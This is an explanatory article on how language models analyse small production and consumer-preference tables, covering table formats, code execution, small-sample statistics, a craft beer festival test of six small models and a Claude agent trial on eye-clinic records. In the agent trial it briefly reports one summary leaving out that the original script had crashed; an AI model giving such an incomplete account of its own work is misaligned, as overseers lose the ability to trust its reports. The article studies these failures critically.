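# Language models as analysts of small production and consumer-preference tables

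## What a small table can show about a trend

Conversational language models like ChatGPT have become a common tool for analysing small tables, such as a brewery's product list, a few years of output figures, or the scores from a tasting. A small table has a few to a few hundred rows and fits whole into a model's prompt, the text the model receives as input. Typically, a producer pastes the table into the chat window and asks what consumers want or which way the market is moving. *Analyzing data with ChatGPT* (2026), a guide from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, recommends a similar routine, and one of its sample requests is to analyse the data and summarise the key insights.

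How far to trust the answer depends first on the table and then on the model, because no model can find information in eight rows that isn't there. In an invented example, a hot sauce maker sells eight products, and eight tasters have scored each one from 1 to 5.

| Sauce | Base | Price (€) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | fruit | 7.00 | 4.3 |
| Pineapple | fruit | 6.50 | 4.0 |
| Peach | fruit | 6.50 | 3.4 |
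| Smoked | tomato | 5.50 | 3.6 |
| Classic red | tomato | 5.00 | 3.5 |
| Garlic | tomato | 5.00 | 3.3 |
| Extra hot | tomato | 5.00 | 3.1 |
| Green | tomato | 4.50 | 3.0 |

### How the table reaches the model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. A sequence has no rows or columns, so a table must be flattened first. The survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025) lists the usual ways of doing this. The most common is Markdown, which separates columns with vertical bars; others include HTML, JSON and plain sentences. As comma-separated values (CSV), the top row of the sauce table becomes "Mango,fruit,7.00,4.3". The 4.3 is tied to the heading "Mean rating" only by its position, fourth in the line.

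*LTEM* (2026) tested the same tables and questions in six text formats and found that the choice between CSV and HTML made little difference to accuracy (0.808 and 0.812), although CSV used 370 tokens and HTML used 612. On HiTab, a benchmark whose tables have nested headings, accuracy fell to about 0.29 in HTML, LaTeX and the paper's proposed format. HiTab's questions may also be harder, but the drop suggests that a producer gains more from a plain table layout than from elaborate markup.

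Giving a model a screenshot of a table is riskier than giving it the table as text. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 77.2% of the questions correctly when it received the tables as images and 85.6% when it received them as HTML. OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may not extract exact values reliably from an image, and advises users who need them to upload a spreadsheet or text file.

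### Reading the cells and running code

Once the table is in the prompt, the model can read the cells and write an answer directly. Any average in that answer is predicted text, like the words around it. The model can instead write a short program, usually in Python, that a computer runs on the table, and read the output before it answers. Many chat products can do either.

Language models that answer directly from a table, without running code, make errors that are easy to miss. In *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026), Table-R1, a model that works this way, answered a question about an average with 918.67, while executed code gave the correct 922. Counting is also a weak point. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered probability questions almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the frequencies, but did much worse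 when it had to count them from raw samples, especially in longer lists. With a tool for running code, its accuracy on the raw samples returned to between 0.97 and 1.0. A producer who pastes in two hundred individual ratings instead of a table of totals is asking the model to do the kind of counting that GPT-4.1-mini did poorly without code.

Larger models show a similar pattern when filtering and adding up data. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested 15 models on structured data from software services, and writing code often worked better than answering directly on those operations. It is also worth explaining column names, since a description of the data fields helped in almost every case. For GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, adding a description raised the accuracy of code-based answers from 0.754 to 0.832.

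Code does not prevent every error, though. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, gave two open-weight models 746 multiple-choice questions about series of numbers. GPT-oss-120b got 65.3% right from the raw figures, 70.4% with code alone and 78.0% with both. Qwen3-next-80b did worse with code alone (56.4%) than with the raw figures (63.5%), and best with both (68.1%). Random guessing would have scored 40.1%. Rechtorík and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that models with code often misinterpreted the results of correct calculations.

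A user may not know which of these routes produced an answer. OpenAI says that ChatGPT writes and runs Python for "some" data-analysis tasks, and that users should review the code, its output and its assumptions before relying on the result. If no code is visible, it is safer to assume that the model read the cells without running code.

### Counts, differences, changes and causes

A conclusion drawn from a table can be unsupported even when the arithmetic is perfect. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) sorts conclusions from tables by how much they assume beyond the data. Descriptive conclusions concern only the recorded rows. Inferential conclusions concern the process that produced the rows, so they also cover cases outside the table. Causal conclusions concern what would happen if somebody intervened.

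A count or a share is the safest finding to take from the sauce table because it depends only on the labels being correct. Three of the eight sauces, or 37.5%, have a fruit base.

Reporting a difference between groups is nearly as safe, as long as it only describes the table. The fruit sauces average 3.9 and the tomato sauces 3.3, a gap of 0.6 points. But a producer who asks about the gap usually wants to know whether fruit sauces do better in general. Gomm and colleagues point out that the same comparison becomes an inference once the question is whether the gap is more than noise. One way to check is to shuffle the labels. There are 56 ways to pick three sauces out of eight and call them "fruit", and four of them produce a gap of at least 0.6 in either direction. If the base made no difference, a gap this large would therefore turn up about 7% of the time. That is a reason to run another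 tasting, but weak evidence for changing the range.

A change over time needs observations from more than one time, which the sauce table lacks.

Identifying the cause of a trend takes even more data. Every fruit sauce in the table costs more than every tomato sauce, so the eight rows cannot separate a taste for fruit from the effect of a higher price, or of any better ingredients the higher price pays for. Adding dates alone would not solve this. In its technical notes on water-quality trends, the US environmental regulator, EPA (2013), writes that one monitoring design "provides no insight into cause(s) of trend", and contrasts it with stronger designs that have baseline data and an untreated site for comparison. The sauce maker could run a similar comparison by serving fruit and tomato versions at the same price, to the same people, without labels. OpenAI suggests telling ChatGPT not to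 treat correlations as causes. This is sensible advice, but it adds no information to the table and at best stops the model from overstating what the table shows.

### Why a snapshot cannot show that anything is rising

A trend claim is a statement that a quantity or preference is rising, falling or shifting over time. A snapshot table, such as the sauce table, records a single time and has no column that allows such a comparison. The number of fruit sauces in the maker's range may have risen from one last year or fallen from six, and the eight rows would be identical either way. A model cannot tell these histories apart by reading the rows or running code on them, so it also has no basis for words such as "emerging", "growing" and "increasingly". Gomm and colleagues class this as insufficient data, meaning that the question may be clear but the available tables lack the information any valid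 answer would need. In their scheme, the correct output is then a statement that the question cannot be resolved.

Launch years in a table of current products give only partial evidence of a trend. If five of eight products date from the past two years, the producer may have sped up its launches, or it may have launched at the same rate for a decade and withdrawn the failures, which no longer appear in the list. To tell which happened, the producer needs the old lists as well as the current one.

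The sauce table has ratings, but many tables that people paste in only list the products on offer. Such a list records what producers decided to make. They may have been guessing at demand, but they also had to consider ingredient costs, equipment, shelf life and competitors. A common type of product can even be less liked than others. Usynin, Shmakova and Rheinberger found this in *One stout to rule them all* (2026) at a beer festival where pale ales were numerous but scored comparatively poorly. Gomm and colleagues describe a similar problem in public health. An official who asks for the average nitrogen dioxide level in each borough gets a figure that reflects where the sensors are, but the policy depends on where people are exposed.

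Ratings come closer to measuring preference, but eight tasters' scores record only what those people thought of those eight sauces on that day. They do not measure what the tasters would pay for, or what people who dislike hot sauce would buy instead.

### Supported, generic, contradicted and misleading claims

A model's answer typically mixes several kinds of statement in the same confident tone, so it helps to name them.

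A *data-supported claim* is one that a reader can derive from the supplied table by a stated calculation. An example is "The fruit sauces averaged 0.6 points more than the tomato sauces."

A *generic claim* is a familiar statement about the market or the type of product that the table does not establish, such as "Consumers are increasingly drawn to sweet and spicy combinations." Such claims appear often in food journalism and trade reports, so they are probably part of the model's prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training rather than from the prompt.

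A *contradicted claim* is one the table shows to be false, such as "most of the range is fruit-based" when five of the eight sauces are tomato.

A *misleading claim* can give the reader a wrong idea without saying anything strictly false. "Fruit sauces still outscore tomato" gets the comparison right, but "still" implies an earlier tasting with the same result, and there was none. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) make similar distinctions when they mark errors in machine-written descriptions of data. Their example of misleading wording is "used to be" where the data record no change.

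Generic claims cause the most trouble because they are often true. Shoppers may well be turning to sweet and spicy flavours, and a good market survey could establish this, but the sauce table doesn't show it. A producer who thinks it does will believe that her own tasters have confirmed the market report, when nobody asked them about it, and will count one source of evidence as two. As a rough check, if somebody could have written the claim before opening the file, it needs a different source.

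### The arithmetic of very small samples

Suppose the producer does have figures for the litres of sauce made in each of the past four years, and they rise every year. The data directly support the claim that output rose every year, so that claim needs no test. It takes inference to judge whether the rise reflects a lasting trend or only the order in which good and bad years happened to fall.

The Mann–Kendall test suits this question because it uses only the order of the figures and does not assume a straight line. *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a page from the US national laboratory PNNL, defines the statistic S as the number of pairs of observations in which the later figure is larger minus the number in which it is smaller. Four figures make six pairs, so a series of four that rises throughout has S = 6, the highest value possible.

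The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no trend. Without a trend, all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders of four different figures would be equally likely. One order rises throughout and one falls throughout. A two-sided test counts both, so the p-value for a perfect rise is 2/24, or 0.083. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05, which four yearly figures cannot produce, however steep the rise. Five figures have 120 possible orders, so a perfect rise gives 2/120, or 0.017. This result is fragile, because swapping the figures for two neighbouring years lowers S from 10 to 8. Ten of the 120 orders are at least that extreme, so the p-value rises to 0.083 again.

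These values also assume that the observations are independent. PNNL notes that this requires enough time between measurements that one is not correlated with the next. Production figures often fail that condition. A maker who plans each year's batches from the previous year's total will get long runs of rising or falling output even when there is no underlying trend, and the calculated p-value will then usually be too small.

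Preference counts have the same problem. Suppose eight tasters compare an old recipe with a new one and six prefer the new. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each taster were equally likely to choose either recipe. Eight tasters can produce 2⁸ = 256 patterns of choices. Exactly six tasters choose the new recipe in 28 of these patterns, exactly seven in 8, and all eight in 1, for a total of 37. Counting the equally uneven results in favour of the old recipe doubles that to 74, and 74/256 is 0.29. So a split at least as uneven as six to two would appear in more than a quarter of such tastings even if the recipes were equally good. Seven out of eight gives 0.07, and only a unanimous panel of eight gets below 0.05. The same three-quarters share among twenty tasters, fifteen to five, gives 0.04. Tasters with no preference are left out of the count, so a panel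 of eight with two undecided members counts as a panel of six.

This arithmetic applies to one question, chosen before anyone looked at the data. A request for "the trends" invites a search through every column and product line for whatever stands out, and a wide enough search will turn up something. Suppose a table has twenty product lines, each with four yearly figures that are pure noise. Each line has a 1 in 12 chance of running perfectly upwards or perfectly downwards, so the chance that at least one does so is about 82%. With five years of figures it is still about 29%. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. If an answer mentions only the line that rose, the reader can't tell that the other nineteen did not. The wording of a request can make this worse. OpenAI's sample request for key insights specifies four to six observations before anyone knows how many real patterns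 the data hold. One standard correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 for twenty product lines. Even six years of unbroken growth would narrowly miss that threshold, at 2/720, or 0.0028.

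## The craft beer festival test of six small models

The closest published test of this kind of analysis is the beer festival study that Usynin, Shmakova and Rheinberger released in March 2026. They gave six language models a list of craft beers, asked for recommendations and a summary of trends, and compared the answers with the opinions of three people who had tasted the beers. They concluded that such models are "not yet powerful enough" to analyse production trends or consumer preferences in this setting. The models made clear mistakes, some of which a reader could catch by counting, but the researchers also asked them for information that the list could not provide.

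### The tasting and the prompt

The tasting took place at the Vienna Kraft brewery's Kraft Bier Fest in Vienna. Three judges scored about 60 beers from 19 producers on a scale from 1 to 5. Visiting Vienna's *Vienna KRAFT Bier Fest* describes an edition where one ticket covered a small measure of any beer on offer. This makes it easy to try unusual beers, but the scores are therefore weak evidence of what the judges would pay for. Stouts, dark beers made with roasted malt, were the best-rated style, which Usynin and colleagues attribute partly to the free access to expensive bottles. Fruit beers that tasted of real fruit also did well, but lagers did not. The researchers attribute the lagers' scores to the festival crowd's appetite for novelty, not to the quality of the beer.

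The judges were researchers in their twenties. Judge A said he loved strong but "not overly strong" Belgian beers with plenty of malt or yeast character. Judge B liked fruited sours (tart beers brewed with fruit), wheat beers, saisons, and fresh, hoppy beers that were not too strong. Judge C wanted sweet, fruity beers with unexpected flavours and disliked harsh alcohol and acidity.

Usynin and colleagues chose models that a festival visitor could run on a laptop, and ran them on a MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory. Five were very small, with three or four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training): Mistral's Ministral 3B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 4B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The sixth, Microsoft's Phi-4, has 14 billion. None of the small models was clearly best on earlier benchmarks. In Mistral's own comparison, *Ministral 3* (2026), its untuned 3B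 model scored 60.1 on a mathematics test, against 29.4 for Gemma and 40.5 for Qwen3, but Gemma did best on trivia and Qwen3 on a broad test of knowledge.

Each model received both tasks in a single prompt, which told it to act as an expert beer sommelier. It first had to recommend exactly five beers from the list to each judge, in order, and justify each choice in up to 40 words. It then had to summarise "recent craft beer consumer trends" in up to 120 words. The instructions told the model to use only trends it could derive from the input and not to invent any, and gave "many IPAs, fruited sours, etc." as examples. (An IPA, or India pale ale, is a hoppy pale beer.) The three taster profiles and the list of beers followed the instructions, with the brewery, name, style and alcohol content of each beer. The prompt mentioned no date field and did not include the judges' scores.

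### How well the models picked beers

Usynin and colleagues checked the recommendations against the scores that each judge had given.

| Measure | Phi-4 | Ministral 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.063 | 3.967 | 3.920 | 3.890 | 3.820 | 3.807 |
| Mean percentile | 0.718 | 0.605 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.560 | 0.498 |
| Hit@5 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
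| nDCG@5 | 0.844 | 0.743 | 0.852 | 0.774 | 0.827 | 0.814 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

*Mean rating* is the average score that the judges had given to the beers a model picked for them. The differences are small. Second-placed Ministral beat last-placed Llama by only 0.16 points per beer, or 2.4 points over all fifteen picks. One or two different choices could have reversed their order.

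*Mean percentile* is easier to interpret, because it places each pick within the judge's own ranking, and random picks would average 0.5. Llama's 0.498 is about what a model would score if it ignored the profiles. With fifteen picks, luck could move the average by about 0.15 in either direction, and only Phi-4 falls outside that range.

Usynin and colleagues probably calculated *Hit@5* as the share of a model's fifteen picks that were among the judge's own five favourites, since all the values in the table are multiples of 1/15. The term normally means the share of users who get at least one relevant item among their recommendations, which is how Abbas, Heep and Sperle (2025) define the hit ratio in *Informed Dataset Selection*. With three judges, that share could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, yet the table contains values such as 0.133 and 0.200. If the first reading is right, Phi-4 found five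 favourites, Gemma and Llama three each, and the other models two each.

If each judge ranked 60 beers, a random pick would have a one in twelve chance of being a favourite, so fifteen random picks would find 1.25 on average. Luck would produce two or more about 36% of the time, three or more about 12%, and five or more about 0.4%. Phi-4 evidently got something useful out of the profiles. For the five smaller models, the results are too close to chance to tell whether they did.

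*nDCG@5*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of the order of the picks. It divides each beer's relevance, which could be the judge's score, by log₂(i + 1), where i is the beer's place in the list. The first beer counts in full, the second at 63% and the fifth at 39%. The measure then adds up the results and divides the total by that of the best possible list, which gives a figure between 0 and 1. A mediocre list can score well. If relevance is the raw score, five beers that a judge rated 3.5 would get 0.78 even if her five favourites had all scored 4.5. Qwen2.5 came first on this measure, slightly ahead of Phi-4, although it found only two favourites.

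*Coverage* is the share of the required recommendations that were valid, so Qwen3's 0.867 means 13 out of 15. Usynin and colleagues report that some answers recommended the same beer twice, or listed fewer than five because the model found no more suitable beers. A short list breaks the instructions, but it may help a user more than one filled with poor matches. Phi-4 supplied all 15, although *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as weaker at following detailed formatting instructions.

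Ministral's recommendations ranked last on nDCG@5 and tied for last on Hit@5, but they ranked second on mean rating and mean percentile, where Llama came last. Usynin and colleagues report surprise that the worst recommender, Ministral, wrote the best trend summary, but whether Ministral was the worst depends on the measure.

The scores are also a flawed answer key, because the prompt told the models to rely on the judges' stated preferences, and the judges did not always follow these themselves. Judge A had asked for beers that were not overly strong, yet his favourites included three with well over 9% alcohol. A model that followed his stated preference would have skipped them and lost marks. Usynin and colleagues also fault Gemma for not offering judge C a single mango beer, but his profile mentions fruity beers, not mango. His enthusiasm for mango appears in his tasting notes, which the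 models did not see. The researchers acknowledge the wider difficulty that judges and models alike had to guess from a beer's style how it would taste.

### Sorting the trend summaries claim by claim

Usynin and colleagues print a trend summary for five of the models and describe the sixth model's answer. They discuss each summary as a whole, but the individual claims differ a good deal in quality. The table sorts the main claims into the categories from the previous section.

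| Claim | Made by | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hazy IPAs, or a strong emphasis on them | Gemma, Llama | Contradicted | The list had two |
| A rise in hazy IPAs | Qwen2.5 | Generic | There was no earlier list |
| Fruited sours are prominent | Gemma | Data-supported | The list had many |
| Fruited sours are growing in popularity | Llama | Generic | There was no earlier list |
| Low-alcohol beers dominate | Ministral | Contradicted | Most beers were of medium strength |
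| Low-alcohol beers are gaining popularity | Gemma, Llama | Generic | There was no earlier list |
| A shift towards lighter styles | Ministral | Generic | There was no earlier list |
| More pastry stouts (sweet, dessert-like stouts) | Gemma, Llama | Generic | Some were on the list, but not an earlier count |
| Gose (a salty, sour wheat beer) is gaining ground | Phi-4 | Generic | There was no earlier list |
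| Hazy IPAs are popular because drinkers want juicy, textured beers | Gemma | Generic | The list held no information on motives |

All five summaries mention hazy IPAs, which are cloudy and fruity, and low-alcohol beers. Both have been fashionable in craft beer, so a model could have mentioned them without seeing the list. Stock suggestions are common outside beer too. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) found that 102 models tended to converge on the same brands when asked for a recommendation.

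Claims about preference are harder to classify. Ministral and Phi-4 both reported a "strong preference" for fruited sours and hazy IPAs. Judge B's profile is the only one of the three that mentions fruited sours, so the claim about sours is accurate for that judge. No profile mentions hazy IPAs, although judge B's liking for hoppy beers comes close. As statements about consumers in general, both claims are generic. The festival scores would have been a better source, but stouts scored higher than pale ales there.

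Usynin and colleagues found Ministral's summary the most appropriate. It refers to "the provided data" and describes the list more than the other summaries do. But its claim that low-alcohol beers dominate is among the most obvious errors in the set, and anyone could check it by sorting the list by alcohol content. The same sentence treats this supposed dominance as a sign of "a shift toward lighter and more approachable styles". A producer could easily miss this inference because the sentence begins with the data and ends with a claim about the market. The summary also says that stouts seemed less common, which a reader could check by counting.

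All five summaries contain at least one claim about change over time, and none mentions that the list has no dates. Usynin and colleagues also treat the list as evidence of change when they give "the emergence of many unique variations of sours" as an example of a factually correct trend that the models found. The list can show that the festival had many kinds of sour beer, but not that they had recently emerged.

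The printed summaries may not be the models' exact words, either. Phi-4's includes "the output suggests", and Qwen2.5's switches to "the model also identifies", so the researchers seem to have paraphrased at least these two. The exact wording matters because "many hazy IPAs" is false, but "hazy IPAs are among the styles on the list" would be true.

### Qwen3's missing summary

Qwen3 4B did not produce a usable trend summary. Its output commented on the recommendations for each judge and on the constraints in the prompt, but included no general observations about the beers. Usynin and colleagues write that it failed "repeatedly" to respond in the expected format, but do not report how many attempts they made.

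The layout of the prompt may have contributed. The model had to write up to fifteen recommendations with justifications before the trend task, and a language model continues from the text it has already written, which by then was mostly about the three judges. The judges were also the only consumers described in the input, so a request for "consumer trends" derived only from the data could reasonably lead back to them. Sending the two tasks separately would show whether Qwen3 was unable to summarise the list or had lost track of the second task.

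The result may also depend on whether the Qwen3 model was in thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that users can turn this mode on or off, but Usynin and colleagues do not report which setting they used. Their result shows only that one 4-billion-parameter model failed in one unknown configuration. It does not establish a failure rate for Qwen3 or for language models in general.

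### How much the design explains

The word "recent" in the prompt creates the biggest difficulty. A single festival's list is a snapshot table, so a strictly correct answer would have described it and declined to name a trend over time. The researchers may have meant "trend" more loosely, since their examples, "many IPAs" and "fruited sours", describe what is common rather than what is growing. If "trend" only means a common style, the task is fair and requires little more than counting. Even on this reading, the claims about many hazy IPAs and dominant low-alcohol beers are wrong, and the claims about growth have no support.

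The examples in the prompt are also a problem because they gave the models two answers in advance. All five summaries mention IPAs and four mention fruited sours. Llama's begins with "many hazy IPAs", which is the first example with "hazy" added, a word that could have come from the two hazy IPAs on the list. Some models may just have copied the prompt, although the usual explanation would be that they fell back on what they had learned in training.

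The taster profiles are another possible source. Ministral's "fruited and floral notes" closely resembles judge B's liking for fruit and floral aromas. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 both mention unexpected flavour combinations, as judge C does. Two of the judges disliked beers that were too strong, which could explain some of the emphasis on low alcohol. Such statements come from the input, as the prompt required, but they present the tastes of three people as a consumer trend. Separating these explanations would require running the prompt again without the examples, and then without the profiles.

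It is also unfair to measure the summaries against the human findings. Usynin and colleagues used scores and tasting notes to work out what the tasters liked. The models had neither, so they could not have known that the stouts at this festival were unusually good. Even the human findings are uncertain for styles with only one beer at the festival. The judges also disagreed. One fruity sour, Parfait Moment, scored 4.0, 4.1 and 2.5, so a model that recommended it would have been right for two judges and wrong for the third.

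The comparison between models is even weaker. Usynin and colleagues included Phi-4 to see whether larger models predict better. It made the best recommendations, but it is the only larger model tested and also differs from the others in its maker and training data. *Ministral 3* describes versions with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that Mistral derived from the same parent model, which would allow a cleaner comparison. Usynin and colleagues report no repeated runs, although a model can give different answers to the same prompt. They also did not score the summaries claim by claim, so their ranking of the summaries reflects an overall impression.

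The paper was not intended as a rigorous evaluation. It includes a request that readers take the science "half-seriously", a mention of a 1 April deadline, and a section on how tasters become less polite as the evening goes on. The printed errors are still real, but the paper's intent is a good reason not to treat it as a benchmark or cite its conclusion without the details.

### Which findings hold up

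The factual errors are still errors even if all of these objections are right. All six models had instructions to use only the data, yet Gemma and Llama exaggerated how common hazy IPAs were. Whatever "trend" meant in the prompt, two beers out of about 60 are not "many" or evidence of "a strong emphasis", and Ministral's claim about low-alcohol beers is also wrong.

The finding that the models made unsupported claims about growth also holds, but it needs more careful interpretation because the prompt asked for recent trends. The prompt also told the models not to fabricate any, and when the two instructions conflicted, all five models that wrote a summary supplied a trend. A producer who pastes in a product list and asks what is trending creates the same conflict, usually without noticing. Telling models of this size to stick to the data is not enough to prevent unsupported claims.

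The test does not support the paper's broader conclusion about consumer preferences, because the researchers gave the models only three short profiles as preference data. It also does not support the paper's other conclusion, that language models are unfamiliar with recent developments in craft beer. The prompt forbade the models to use outside knowledge, and their answers were still full of familiar ideas about the craft beer market, relying on them too much if anything.

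### Tests with larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available. Doing so would be easy, since the list is short and the prompt is public. A frontier model that can run code should easily find that two of the 60 beers are hazy IPAs. The festival results for small models don't show whether it would also point out that the list has no dates.

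Other research on drinks covers larger models but tests recommendations rather than trend summaries. *SommBench* (Brach, Bedej and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on wine, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The best model answered 97% of the wine theory questions correctly, but the models did much worse at judging whether a wine suited a dish. This task used 1,000 pairings that a professional sommelier had labelled good or bad. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0 and 0.39, and many approved pairings too readily. The labels reflect one expert's taste, so part of the gap may be legitimate disagreement. Still, the gap suggests that Phi-4's trouble with the judges' favourites was not only due to knowing too little about beer.

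The closest later test with beer drinkers is in *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), which used a 2019 survey in which American shoppers chose between two six-packs or bought neither. It tested Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model that had failed to write a summary, with thinking mode off. The model received a profile of each shopper that included age, income and usual type of beer. It correctly predicted 48.3% of the choices made by 100 shoppers whose choices it had not seen. A statistical model that used the same profiles, but had also learned from the choices of the survey's other 1,191 shoppers, reached 54.0%.

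Arcanjo and colleagues also tried a less direct method. They asked the language model how much a shopper would pay for features such as an eco-label or local brewing, and calculated the likely choice from its answers. These predictions were right 48.2% of the time with the shopper's profile and 40.6% without it, compared with 35.1% for a method that used no information about preferences. So a short profile helped predict what a beer drinker would choose, but data on what other people had chosen helped more.

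## Trials with consumer, business and clinical records

The models in the beer festival study had no customer records. In other trials, researchers gave a language model real reviews, survey answers or patient records and compared its analysis with the data. Most of these datasets are far larger than a producer's table, so the models' error rates do not apply directly to small tables, but many of the same errors could occur there.

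### Product reviews and food surveys

Bervar and Bertoncel (2025), in *Good Practice for Product Management Decision-Making*, used ChatGPT to analyse Amazon reviews of arts, crafts and sewing products and compared its results with a manual review. ChatGPT was good at finding the main topics, such as software problems and unreliable products, but it sometimes missed details and altered some of the reviews it gave as examples.

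For a producer, the altered reviews are the more serious problem. Readers treat customer quotes as raw data, and a small wording change can turn a mild complaint into a strong one. But this error is easy to catch, because searching the file for the quoted words will find nothing.

Bervar and Bertoncel used only reviews of selected products from a dataset of nearly nine million reviews. Saying that errors happened "sometimes" does not give an error rate, and one product category cannot show how ChatGPT would do with reviews of food or drink. Even a perfect summary would describe only the people who write reviews, and Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) warn in *Integrating Cutting-Edge Technologies in Food Sensory and Consumer Science* that these people do not fully represent consumers.

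Comments from a tasting panel would be a more relevant test for a food producer. Visalli's *A dataset of annotated free comments on the sensory perception of madeleines* provides comments from 200 consumers who each tasted six samples. Two of the samples were the same madeleine, so any difference a model reports between them is a false alarm.

In *Exploring the potential of large language models in nutrition behavior prediction*, Madhavan, Sahu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 914 undergraduates at Indian agricultural universities and gave each a score for healthy eating. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could run code in ChatGPT, some students' scores along with details such as family income and knowledge of nutrition, and asked it to predict the other students' scores. When the model had more scores to learn from, its predictions no longer differed significantly from the true scores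 on average.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The test compared averages, so a model could pass it by giving every student the same typical score. The test also became easier to pass as the model received more data, because fewer students remained to check it against. The number remaining fell from 457 with half of the students in the training data to 91 with 90%. This made the margin of error about 2.2 times as wide, so an error that was significant in the larger group might not be in the smaller one.

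### Models that play the consumer

Part of the prompt in that trial addressed GPT-4o as if it were one of the students. This blurs the distinction between using a model to analyse what consumers reported and using it to simulate a consumer's answers.

Simulated consumers have a mixed record. In *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies* (2025), ChatGPT commented favourably on almost every hypothetical recipe, including those with worm meal and fish oil, possibly because most published writing about food is positive. *TasteBench* (2026) had better results with 215 plant-based products. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 65.4% of pairs correctly, about as many as the median untrained human panellist (65.0%). In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a GPT model reproduced differences in households' views of inflation, for example by income, but lacked a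 consistent model of consumer prices.

None of these results shows whether a model can read a table. Gemini might correctly predict that a mango sauce will do well, but it would be using prior knowledge rather than the data from the producer's eight tasters.

### An agent on eye-clinic records

The most detailed trial was published in September 2026 by Wu, Fu and colleagues. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out several steps of a task by itself. The data covered 7,802 eyes treated for a disease of the retina at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. An earlier study had published its results and code, so Wu and colleagues could check the agent's work against them.

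Depending on the run, the agent had to propose research questions, plan and carry out an analysis, or follow a plan that the researchers had written. Each of these three tasks ran three times on each of three versions of Claude, for a total of 27 runs.

| Stage | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing questions | All 18 questions made clinical sense | A third concerned the same prominent theme, and three needed data that the file lacked |
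| Planning | All nine plans chose a suitable statistical framework | Some were vague about how to treat particular variables |
| Running the analysis | Estimates of median times nearly matched in all 17 completed runs | Eight runs analysed the wrong number of eyes, and many used a faulty formula |
| Reporting the numbers | The text nearly always matched the output | One summary left out that the original script had crashed |
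| Writing the summary | 8 of 17 were fully satisfactory | 7 had minor problems and 2 had serious errors |

Seven of the eight runs with the wrong number of eyes for the main outcome had 5,794 instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues trace the missing 184 to a strict inequality in the code, which drops cases that fall exactly on a boundary. The same mistake is easy to make with a small table. In the hot sauce example, four sauces cost more than €5, but seven cost €5 or more.

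The code ran and the median times hardly changed, so nothing in the output revealed this error. With two of the three versions of Claude, every run that wrote its own plan dropped the same 184 eyes, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that an answer is right.

With a detailed plan from the researchers, the agent got the number of eyes right in seven of the eight completed runs, but it made another error. It included the number of injections in a formula, although the researchers had told it not to and explained why. The formula estimates how much sooner eyes reach good vision if they start with better vision. In the published analysis, starting with five more letters on the eye chart raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. In three of the runs that included injections, the estimate was only 22% to 26%. Wu and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions to include something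 more reliably than instructions to leave something out. This may be one reason the instruction not to invent trends failed in the beer study.

One of the two serious errors in the summaries was a claim that a drug was better than its alternative for the main outcome, which the published analysis had not found. The other, in a separate run, came from faulty code that reversed the direction of a result, so that eyes with better vision at the start seemed to keep good vision for less time. The agent confidently reported this result as paradoxical when it should have treated it as a possible mistake.

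A reviewer judged the summaries as prose, against the published paper, so the figure of 8 out of 17 doesn't measure how many analyses were correct. Three of the eight satisfactory summaries came from runs that had dropped the 184 eyes. A finding that was not in the paper could also count as a fault, even if the data supported it. The paper itself is an imperfect standard, because its code did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient.

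Claude could recall some of the published results when Wu and colleagues asked for them without supplying the data. In the trial, however, its summaries used the incorrect figures it had calculated instead of the ones it could recall.

The study used one model and one carefully cleaned dataset, so it cannot provide a general error rate, and its statistics were much harder than anything a sauce maker needs. Some of the failures were also easy to fix. The agent had not tested its statistical assumptions in any of the original runs, but it did so in 17 of 18 runs when Wu and colleagues told it to.

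### Real numbers in the wrong place

Wu and colleagues could compare each summary with the output of its code. This is harder with a long report based on many experiments, where a correct figure can end up in the wrong sentence. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond fabrication*, using papers that nine AI agents had written for a benchmark of open scientific questions. The agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several developers of open-weight models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 papers and tried to trace each one by hand to the files the agent had saved.

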